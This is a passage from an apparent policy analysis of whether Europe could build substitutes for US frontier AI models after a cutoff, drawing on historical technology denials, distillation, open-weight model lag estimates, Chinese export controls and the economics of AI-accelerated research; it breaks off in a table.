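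The gains lasted long after the blockade ended. For every extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade, it had two or three extra in 1840 and five or six extra in 1887. The French industry as a whole grew about threefold by 1840 and fivefold by 1887, so the favoured departments roughly kept their head start. The benefit to the wider economy faded sooner. In the published version of the study, Juhász (2018) reports higher industrial value added per head in these regions until the second half of the 19th century, but not later. The long-run estimates are less certain than the short-run ones because, by the usual statistical test, the change in distance only weakly predicts spinning capacity in 1812.

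France imported more cotton goods than it exported before the wars, but by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports. These exports are evidence against the economic historian Eli Heckscher, who in 1922 dismissed the wartime mills as dependent on artificial protection. The mills' survival at home is weaker evidence that they could compete, because France kept tariffs on British cotton goods after the wars.

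The French cotton-spinning case is the best historical evidence that losing a foreign supplier can create a lasting industry, but it only partly applies to AI. French spinners benefited when Napoleon kept out finished yarn, but were hurt when Britain withheld machines and experienced workers. A frontier model resembles both the yarn and the machines, because a cutoff of US models would bring Mistral customers but take a tool away from its engineers.

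Juhász warns against using her results to argue for protection now. In an interview with the American Economic Association (Smith, 2018, *Testing the infant-industry argument*), she says that international companies can move technology and people around the world much more easily than in Napoleon's time, so a country may be able to reach the frontier without protection. She also says that the infant-industry argument works only for countries behind the frontier. Europe is behind the frontier in language models.

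### The computer France could not buy

In 1964 the American company Control Data announced the CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. France's Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both civil research and the weapons programme, was interested. But that April, President Johnson's administration had adopted a policy against approving exports that would directly help build a strategic nuclear force outside NATO's control. The US government refused the export licence in May 1965, according to the historian Pierre Mounier-Kuhn's slides *Les supercalculateurs* (2013).

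France already had a computer industry and many skilled users. French companies had built computers since the 1950s, and by 1969 the country had 148 large machines of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. But no French company could match the fastest American designs.

The French government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 and created a national computer company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII). The refused licence was one reason. Another was that General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's best-known computer maker, in 1964, and French officials feared losing the whole industry to American owners.

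CII did not build a substitute for the CDC 6600. Mounier-Kuhn notes that the plan concentrated on mid-range business computers and that its proposal for a very large machine stayed vague. The company's Iris 80 was roughly on the level of IBM's 360/60, a general-purpose computer slower than the CDC 6600. CII also relied on American technology, building its first large model under licence from the Californian firm Scientific Data Systems.

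The embargo soon became much weaker. In October 1966, 17 months after the refusal, French finance minister Michel Debré and US Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler agreed that the commission's civil branch could buy American machines. It acquired a CDC 6600 a year later and a large IBM computer in 1968. The ban remained for the military branch, but France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The best customer for a French supercomputer could therefore buy an American one before CII could have designed its own.

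Declassified American memos show that almost ten years later, the plan had done little for the weapons designers. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt report in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (about September 1975) that France had ordered a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600, for nuclear weapons design. The following spring, Henry Kissinger recommended in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* that the president approve the sale. He wrote that without it, the French might have to combine several less advanced American computers they already owned. He thought a refusal might slow their nuclear forces somewhat but would not stop them.

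By then the United States had been secretly helping the French nuclear programme for several years. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* quotes Kissinger explaining that the real return was "the basic orientation of French policy". France regained access because its relations with Washington improved, and CII contributed little to this.

CII ceased to be an independent company in 1975, when the government merged it with the American-controlled Honeywell-Bull. The government had hoped for an ordinary industrial business, but the state became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer, according to the journal article *Plan Calcul* (2022).

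### From Symphonie to Ariane

According to ESA's *1964-2014*, France and West Germany agreed in June 1967 to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* lists their planned coverage as Europe, Africa, the Near East and the Western Hemisphere. The two governments originally wanted the satellites to compete with Intelsat, the American-led organisation that ran most international satellite communications.

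Europe could build the Symphonie satellites but had no rocket to launch them because its joint Europa programme had failed. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA agreed to launch them on the condition that they serve experimental and humanitarian purposes, not commercial ones. This ended the plan to compete with Intelsat. The satellites went up from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975.

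European governments approved a new rocket, Ariane, in 1973, and it first flew in December 1979. The approval came before either Symphonie launch and followed years of failures with the Europa rocket, so NASA's condition was not the only cause. But the condition gave supporters of a European rocket a very good example of the harm dependence could do. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* says that the "catch" in the Symphonie launches influenced European space decisions for years. Airbus has an interest in that account, since its predecessors worked on Symphonie and it co-owns the company that builds Ariane.

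Ariane had to find customers around the world because European governments had too few missions to sustain the planned rate of launches, according to the man who proposed the company Arianespace (Via Satellite, 2026). He dates the first order from Intelsat to 1977 and says it made his proposal more credible. Ariane's backers had wanted to escape Intelsat's dominance, but Intelsat became one of their best customers. According to Arianespace (2020), Galaxy 17 was the 38th Intelsat satellite launched on Ariane since 1983 when it flew in 2007, and Ariane had launched more than 60% of the Intelsat satellites then in service.

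Part of this success was luck. The United States had planned to launch most satellites on the Space Shuttle and neglected its ordinary rockets. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Washington stopped using shuttles for commercial satellites, and Ariane was available to launch them instead.

Ariane's lead did not last either. SpaceX later cut prices with reusable rockets. Dubois's *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* describes how problems with two new rockets again left Europe short of its own launches. One of them, Vega C, failed on its first commercial flight.

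### China without the best chips or models

The US government restricts China's access to advanced chips, while American AI companies decide whether to sell China access to their models. A developer that can't buy new chips can keep using those it has, so it falls behind gradually as competitors install better ones. Making substitute chips requires factories and very specialised machines. A company can lose access to a model overnight, but it can train another if it has enough chips and a few hundred good engineers.

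The United States introduced broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. China was already spending heavily on its own semiconductors. Its main state chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The controls may therefore have increased investment, but they did not start it, and three rounds are too few to measure their effect.

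Reiners reports that the Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia chips in 2025 because it thought tight restrictions on China would hand the market to Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Officials' fear of a Chinese substitute does not establish how good that substitute was. Nvidia also lobbied for permission to sell to China because it wanted to keep its customers there.

Chinese models have made impressive progress under the controls. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* attributes their worldwide gains to low cost and growing capability. Several Chinese models rank above Mistral's Large 4, even though Mistral can buy Nvidia's best chips. The ranking doesn't show that denial helps, because China has more AI engineers than Europe and a huge home market, and its developers might have done even better with unlimited American chips.

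They also did much of this work on American hardware. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with the first controls, and the US banned its sale there in 2023. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that China can replace Nvidia.

DeepSeek's statements point to chips as the main constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In the technical report on its V3.2 model a year later, DeepSeek said the model's world knowledge was narrower than that of the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. A developer has some incentive to blame foreign restrictions for its weaknesses, but the explanation is plausible. The US rule of November 2026 on renting out chips abroad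 also supports it, since Chinese companies would have little need for foreign data centres if they had enough good chips at home.

OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. It had never officially sold its services there, but many Chinese developers had found ways to use them. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) quickly offered discounts or free use to customers who switched. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms from China or other unsupported countries, so a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer become a customer.

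These bans probably sent some customers to Chinese developers, but they can't explain how those developers became good. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, two months before OpenAI's block took effect. Beijing had already blocked ChatGPT and required public chatbots to register with the authorities, so Chinese companies had a protected home market whatever OpenAI did. Europe has no comparable barrier to American models.

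The restrictions on Mythos have created demand for a substitute. According to The Decoder, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, wants China to build its own equivalent. Whether China can do so depends largely on the chips it has.

If the US cut Europe off from its models alone, Mistral could still buy Nvidia chips, so Europe would be better supplied than China in the most important respect. If the US withheld chips too, Mistral would face the shortage that DeepSeek complains about, without China's experience of working around it.

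### Public money and imported technology

European governments funded the Franco-German search engine Quaero even though Europe had not been denied access to Google. Grimm recalls that they tried to build their own Google in 2005. After disagreements, the Germans left to start a separate project, Theseus, and both projects had ended by 2013. Europeans could use Google for free throughout, so they had no reason to put up with a worse search engine while its makers learned. Cutting Europe off from US AI models would remove that problem only for as long as the restrictions lasted.

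Grimm argues from economic history that poorer countries have caught up by importing and adopting foreign technology. Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea got rich by joining global manufacturing. In his view, import substitution held back Mexico, Argentina and Brazil for much of the 20th century. This policy used high trade barriers to replace imported manufactured goods with domestic ones.

The East Asian record is less one-sided than that. Juhász says in Smith's article that industrial policy coincided with spectacular growth in South Korea and Taiwan and with stagnation in Latin America. She chose "coincided" carefully, since neither record proves what the policy did. South Korea protected its home market while importing machines and buying foreign licences, and the government tied cheap loans to export targets. Korean shipbuilders therefore could not rely on captive domestic customers forever,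 because foreign buyers would show whether their ships were good enough.

Europe could copy much of this without losing access to American models. Its companies could keep using them while governments gave Mistral large contracts on condition that it also won customers outside Europe. A cut-off would take away the imported technology that this approach combines with government support.

### The cases people forget

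The cases that people remember are a biased sample. A country that builds a successful rocket after being denied the technology celebrates it for decades, while a failed project loses its funding and is largely forgotten. Suppose ten countries are denied a technology and three build a good substitute. If later writers remember all three successes but only two of the seven failures, they will calculate a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 30%.

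The Soviet Union is one of the countries that failed to catch up. Western governments restricted its access to advanced computers for most of the Cold War. In the late 1960s it decided to copy IBM's System/360, which led to a family of Soviet-bloc machines. Even with plenty of scientists, a long time horizon, no competition from imports and state customers who had to take what they got, the Soviet bloc's computers remained well behind Western ones.

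The historical cases are also biased because governments have most reason to deny a technology to countries that could make good use of it, and those countries are often close to developing it themselves. France had experienced weapons physicists and China had strong AI developers before either lost access to American equipment. Progress after a denial can therefore look like a result of the denial when it would have happened anyway.

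Juhász's study largely avoids both problems within France because she compared departments that gained mills with those that lost them, and included 28 that had no mechanical spinning in either year. But she can't correct for the choice of industry. Cotton spinning was one of the great successes of the 19th century, and an equally careful study of an industry that declined after the blockade would give a different impression.

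### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

Five conditions seem to have mattered in the older cases. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a European attempt to match the best American models after a cut-off. There are too few cases to estimate the chance of success, but the comparison can suggest where such an attempt would struggle.

| Condition | French cotton | Plan Calcul | Ariane | European frontier model |
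|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known technology | Yes, but experience was scarce | Yes | Yes | Largely |
| Steady target | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Committed buyer | Weavers short of British yarn | The state, for ordinary computers | Governments, then Intelsat | Few so far |
| Available inputs | Raw cotton, at a high price | Partly American designs | Yes | Chips mostly from the United States |
| Long horizon | About ten years of protection | Nine years | Decades of state support | Uncertain |

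Enough is known about the technology for others to follow. Researchers have published the basic methods for training large models, and anyone can study the weights of the Chinese ones. Mistral's Large 4 model shows that the company can use this knowledge. But the leading laboratories keep their newest methods secret, and much of what their engineers know comes from training runs that few Europeans have seen. French spinners had the same problem when they had blueprints of British machines but lacked people who had run them.

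The speed at which AI models improve is a much bigger problem. Ariane took more than six years from approval to first flight, and the satellites waiting for it still needed much the same kind of rocket. Six years before Mistral presented Large 4, the best-known language model was GPT-3, which would no longer be an acceptable substitute for Claude. French cotton spinners managed to catch up with a technology that was improving quickly, as better spinning machines had cut the price of fine British yarn to a tenth in about ten years. But the blockade kept most of that cheap yarn out of northern France for years. A European developer would need similarly long protection, or would have to improve as fast as the Americans from the start.

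Ariane's history suggests that European governments alone would be too small a customer. The proposed EU cloud rules would reserve only about a tenth of public-sector uses largely for European suppliers. Mistral also sells to large private companies, some outside the EU, and these are a better basis for growth if they remain customers.

Europe would depend for inputs such as chips on the same government that had cut it off. Nvidia is American, and Reiners notes that the EU has received no guarantee, even an informal one, of future access to advanced US chips. European developers could start from Chinese open-weight models, but Beijing may restrict those too. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that China's commerce ministry has talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Weights that Europeans have already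 downloaded would quickly become outdated.

French spinners invested even though they could not know that the blockade would last for years. Cheap, durable machines made this much less risky. An early spinning jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages and lasted about ten years, so a new firm could start small and recover its money before British yarn returned. A firm building a data centre that costs billions of euros cannot start this small.

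## Can a developer catch up without access to the best models?

A developer can stay within a year or two of the leading models without using them, as long as it has enough computing power and the leaders' knowledge keeps reaching it. Losing access to American models would block only some of that knowledge. Published research, experienced engineers and Chinese open-weight models would still reach Europe, though China has proposed export controls on its strongest models.

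### How followers learn from leaders

Researchers publish their methods, and engineers take their experience with them when they change jobs. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers moving from OpenAI to Mistral. Others move in the opposite direction, partly for higher pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

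Knowing that something can be done also helps. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason through a problem before answering, several developers produced their own within months, some using several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

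Followers can also use stronger models directly, by building on an open-weight one, having one write training examples (known as synthetic data), or using one to write and test code. *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* describes a legal research system that runs on small open-weight models but relies on frontier models to write its code and test how well the small ones perform.

| Route | What a follower gains | After a cut-off from US models |
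|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and results | Open while leaders publish |
| Staff who change jobs | Experience of large training runs | Open |
| Open-weight models | A base to build on, or a teacher | Open for Chinese and European models and for copies already downloaded |
| Distillation and synthetic data | Training examples from a stronger model | Closed for the withdrawn models |
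| Coding help | Faster engineering | Limited to the next-best model |
| Knowing that something works | A reason to invest in it | Open while leaders announce results |

Export law could in principle restrict staff too, but the June order reportedly covered the use of two models, not engineers' knowledge.

Copying doesn't remove the need for computing power. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so they can't be getting most of their methods just by copying. Leaders also learn from followers, especially those that publish their weights. And a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own.

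### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer collects a large set of questions, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It stores the answers, including the teacher's reasoning if that is visible, and discards those that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers one token at a time, adjusting the student's weights to reduce

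L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> ln p(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here x is the question, y<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the answer so far. A token adds 2.3 to L if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if the probability is 90%.

In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. API customers rarely see all of these probabilities, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can, so in this respect a downloaded Chinese model can be a better teacher than Claude.

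Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, according to Epoch AI, while developers train large models from scratch on trillions. But a student model needs to be fairly large to learn much from the original model. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%. Student models scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion, and 33.8% with 1.5 billion, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

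Distilled models also tend to be weaker at recalling facts and at tasks unlike those in their training data. Distillation doesn't give the developer the teacher's training data, software or computing capacity. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs reinforcement learning, in which it improves through trial and error. The developer has to build the practice tasks and pay for the computing. A leader can also reserve its strongest model for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which leaves most followers without access to it.

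Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. The evidence is thin. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but other improvements contributed to that result. The investment firm Sequoia Capital similarly believes that distillation shortens the expensive final stage between a strong base model and a near-frontier system but doesn't fully explain China's lead in open models.

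### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was getting around its access restrictions.

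Distillation from Claude could have improved MiniMax's models considerably, but it probably explains little of DeepSeek's success. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, Moonshot would have obtained 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion, less than a third of the number needed to distil R1.

Outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies. Developers also send Claude many questions when they only want to compare it with their own models, so some of the exchanges may not have been for training. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, and it used the accusations to argue for strict controls on chip exports.

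Anthropic did not sell Claude in China when it made these accusations, so if they are true, the ban on access failed to stop determined competitors. A European developer that obeyed a cut-off would be at a disadvantage against one that opened false accounts.

European developers can't freely distil American models even when they have access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using the models' outputs to train competing models. Mistral would break its contract if it trained its next model on Claude's answers, so a cut-off would not take away training data it was allowed to use. Losing coding help would matter more, although it is less clear how far the same terms let a rival laboratory use that help. Open-weight models are the obvious legal option for distillation. DeepSeek, for example, published R1 under a licence that expressly permits it.

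### How far behind are open-weight models?

To estimate the average four-month lag since January 2026, Epoch AI calculated a lag for each day from January 1 to May 28. It took the best open-weight model available that day, found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, and counted the time since that date.

The result depends on what "clearly better" means. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because a model can count as level despite a lower score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 at its release in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the two could still count as level if the scores were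 uncertain enough. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests and they include no active defenders.

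Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, shows how much the lag depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Comparable US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |
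| Overall capability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

Two months earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to the news site Signal and Syntax. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. That fits the estimate Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks after he gave it, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Both claims can be true, because a model can match the leaders in ordinary programming and still be much worse at breaking into computers.

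### Why equal scores may not mean equal models

When a test's questions are public, developers may train on them by accident or keep adjusting a model until its score rises. Both raise the score more than they raise the model's usefulness.

*How far behind are open models* measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models (those with unpublished weights) on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to reach each score and the first open-weight model to do so. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. On both kinds, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

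In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 also came closer to GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark than on a private one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, it scored 75.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.0%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against 78.0%. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

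Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a faulty installation can lower the models' scores. OpenAI had access to some questions in FrontierMath, which counts as private in the comparison, and this may have helped its models reach high scores early.

The newest open-weight models seem to be good at real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast, whereas nobody used R1 for anything economically valuable. *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* expects that GLM-5.2 could do most of what its author uses American models for, with more guidance and checking. It also warns that a gap of even a few months can be decisive in cyber defence, where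 an attacker needs to find only one hole.

The better estimate is probably eight to ten months for unfamiliar and difficult work, and four to six months for tasks that resemble the public tests.

### How much computing does catching up take?

Followers benefit from better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this requirement had halved about every 8 months (range 5 to 14), or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3).

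Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). If algorithms become e times more efficient each year, repeating the result n years later takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ e<sup>n</sup> operations.

| Years after the original | Operations needed if e = 3 | Operations needed if e = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 8.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
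| 2 | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips for two months. If each chip performed 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a plausible rate for recent Nvidia hardware, training took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With that much computing, Mistral would have to wait almost three years to repeat the original run if e is 3, and a little under two years if e is 6.

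Actual followers have been much faster than this. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly exceeded Grok 4's score on Epoch AI's index less than seven months after Grok 4's release, using an estimated 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, 86 times fewer than Grok 4. Even e = 6 would explain less than a threefold reduction over that period. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, as Epoch AI notes, which explains part of the difference, and the estimate of its computing may be wrong. Moonshot may also have gained from distillation and from careful preparation for public tests.

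The calculation can also be too optimistic. Some advances, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more computing in large training runs than in small ones, so a small developer gains less from them than the average e suggests.

### Why a lag can stay constant

A follower with less computing doesn't have to fall further behind every year. Suppose both sides' computing grows by a factor g a year and both use the same algorithms, so that the effective computing of each grows by g × e a year. The follower has a fraction f of the leader's computing. It reaches the leader's earlier level after a lag of L years, when growth has made up for the smaller starting amount:

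f × (g × e)<sup>L</sup> = 1, so L = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g × e)

Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 80%, so f = 1/16. If g is 5 and e is 3, the lag is ln 16 ÷ ln 15, or about 1.02 years. The formula doesn't depend on time, so with the same values Europe would still be about a year behind in 2030.

Regional shares are a poor stand-in for individual developers, because no single company controls all the chips in Europe or the United States. But the lag depends only on the logarithm of f, so even a large error has a limited effect. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would be 20 months behind instead of 12.

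For Chinese developers, which Epoch AI describes as having roughly a tenth of the leaders' computing power, the formula gives a lag of about ten months. That is close to the eight-to-ten-month lag on private benchmarks and more than double Epoch AI's own estimate of four months. The match with the private benchmarks may be a coincidence, because the values of g and e are illustrative. Mistral's lag of four to seven months on a public index is also much shorter than the formula would predict from its small number of chips.

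The lag stays constant only if computing and algorithms improve at the same rate on both sides. The table starts from Europe's 12-month lag and shows how it changes if the rates differ.

| Assumption | Lag at the start | Lag after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal growth and equal algorithms | 12 months | 12 months |
| New algorithms always reach the follower a year late | 17 months | 17 months |
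| The follower's algorithms improve by a factor of 2 a year, the leader's by 3 | 12 months | 18 months |
| The follower's computing grows by a factor of 3 a year, the leader's by 5 | 12 months | 19 months |
| Slower algorithms and slower computing growth together | 12 months | 24 months |

If secrecy only delays the spread of a method, it adds to the lag once. The lag would grow every year if the leaders stopped publishing and the follower's researchers found improvements more slowly than the leaders' did. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 already gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method in 2023. Methods still spread when staff change employers and through the Chinese developers that publish their work. A leader that sped up its research with its own AI could also improve its algorithms faster than its competitors could.

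Countries' shares of computing power may well diverge, since American companies are building data centres far faster than anyone else. Chinese developers face this problem too. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### China's proposed export controls

Chinese open-weight models matter to Europe because they make up for a lack of computing power. A developer that downloads one can start four to ten months behind the leaders, however few chips it has. Without one, its lag depends on its own computing power. In the calculation above, that lag is 12 months for a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips and 20 months for one with a hundredth.

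The Decoder reports that a Chinese expert panel outlined a possible system of controls in May 2026, before the talks with developers that Reuters reported in July. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay in China or not be released at all.

On October 16 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights of any large model that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. No released Chinese model had passed the training threshold by October 20, and the largest training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Four models had passed the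 parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The top-ten condition could cover many more, because a model might qualify through its popularity, safety or training efficiency as well as its performance.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, under which a model above the size or ranking threshold would need a licence only if its developer trained it on "important data". Chinese regulators use that term for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. If this reading is correct, a developer could avoid the controls by not training on such data.

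China's draft export rules exempt technology that is already public, so Europeans could keep using the weights they have. The rules also exempt access through APIs, websites and apps (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026), but running a covered model on servers in Europe would count as an export. European customers who turned to Chinese models to escape an American cut-off would therefore still depend on online access that could be cut off from abroad.

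China's AI export rules have had a modest effect so far. Developers have had to register certain exports since October 16. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. The government also plans automatic licences for some open-source exports. The consultation on the proposed controls closed on November 15. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published on November 20, called the scope of both the controls and the registration duty unsettled. On December 3, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

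Some Chinese developers have become more cautious before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since Epoch AI had already noticed in April that it was moving towards closed releases. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before releasing them. European security teams that lost access to Mythos would therefore find the newest Chinese models less useful for the work Mythos does best.

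The proposed rules also give developers a reason to publish large models early, because weights already in the public domain would remain exempt. Europe could therefore see a burst of strong open-weight releases before the controls take effect and far fewer afterwards. Those models would give European developers a good starting point for perhaps a year, after which they would need newer weights or many more chips of their own.

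## Are the leading laboratories close to recursive self-improvement?

The leading laboratories are probably not yet close to recursive self-improvement, but the public evidence is too thin to rule it out for the next few years. AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and speeds up research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though nobody has measured well by how much. For progress to feed on itself, each generation of models would have to speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. A rough estimate from September 2026 puts the effect at about 60% of the necessary strength.

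### Code, speed and self-sustaining growth

The debate conflates three claims: that AI writes much of the code, that AI speeds up research, and that research then keeps accelerating without more staff or computers. A laboratory where AI writes all the code may still progress slowly if its engineers spend their days waiting for experiments to finish. A laboratory that has doubled its pace may also stay at that pace for years.

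"Recursive self-improvement" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses it to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company says this has not happened. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found the term used so inconsistently that they chose another in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if staff, training computers and other outside inputs stay constant.

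Full automation of AI research and acceleration don't have to come together. Cunningham and colleagues argue that fully automated research would still slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements rose fast enough. They are disputing the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". Research can also accelerate while people still choose the projects. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, criticised Anthropic for overlooking that possibility. Acceleration is the more useful test here because a developer trying to catch up cares about the leader's pace, whoever does the work.

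### A model of the feedback

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the quality of AI software. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing. Let L stand for research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 41%. β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of software quality lowers the growth rate by 29%, because researchers have already made the easier improvements.

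With human researchers alone, progress slows down unless the laboratory keeps hiring. AI could change this, because better software also supplies research effort: the same computers can do more of the research. In the simplest version, research effort rises in proportion to software quality. Putting A in place of L gives a growth rate proportional to

A<sup>λ−β</sup>

Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β. The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take if the first took 12 months.

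| Doubling | λ exceeds β by 0.3 | λ equals β | β exceeds λ by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
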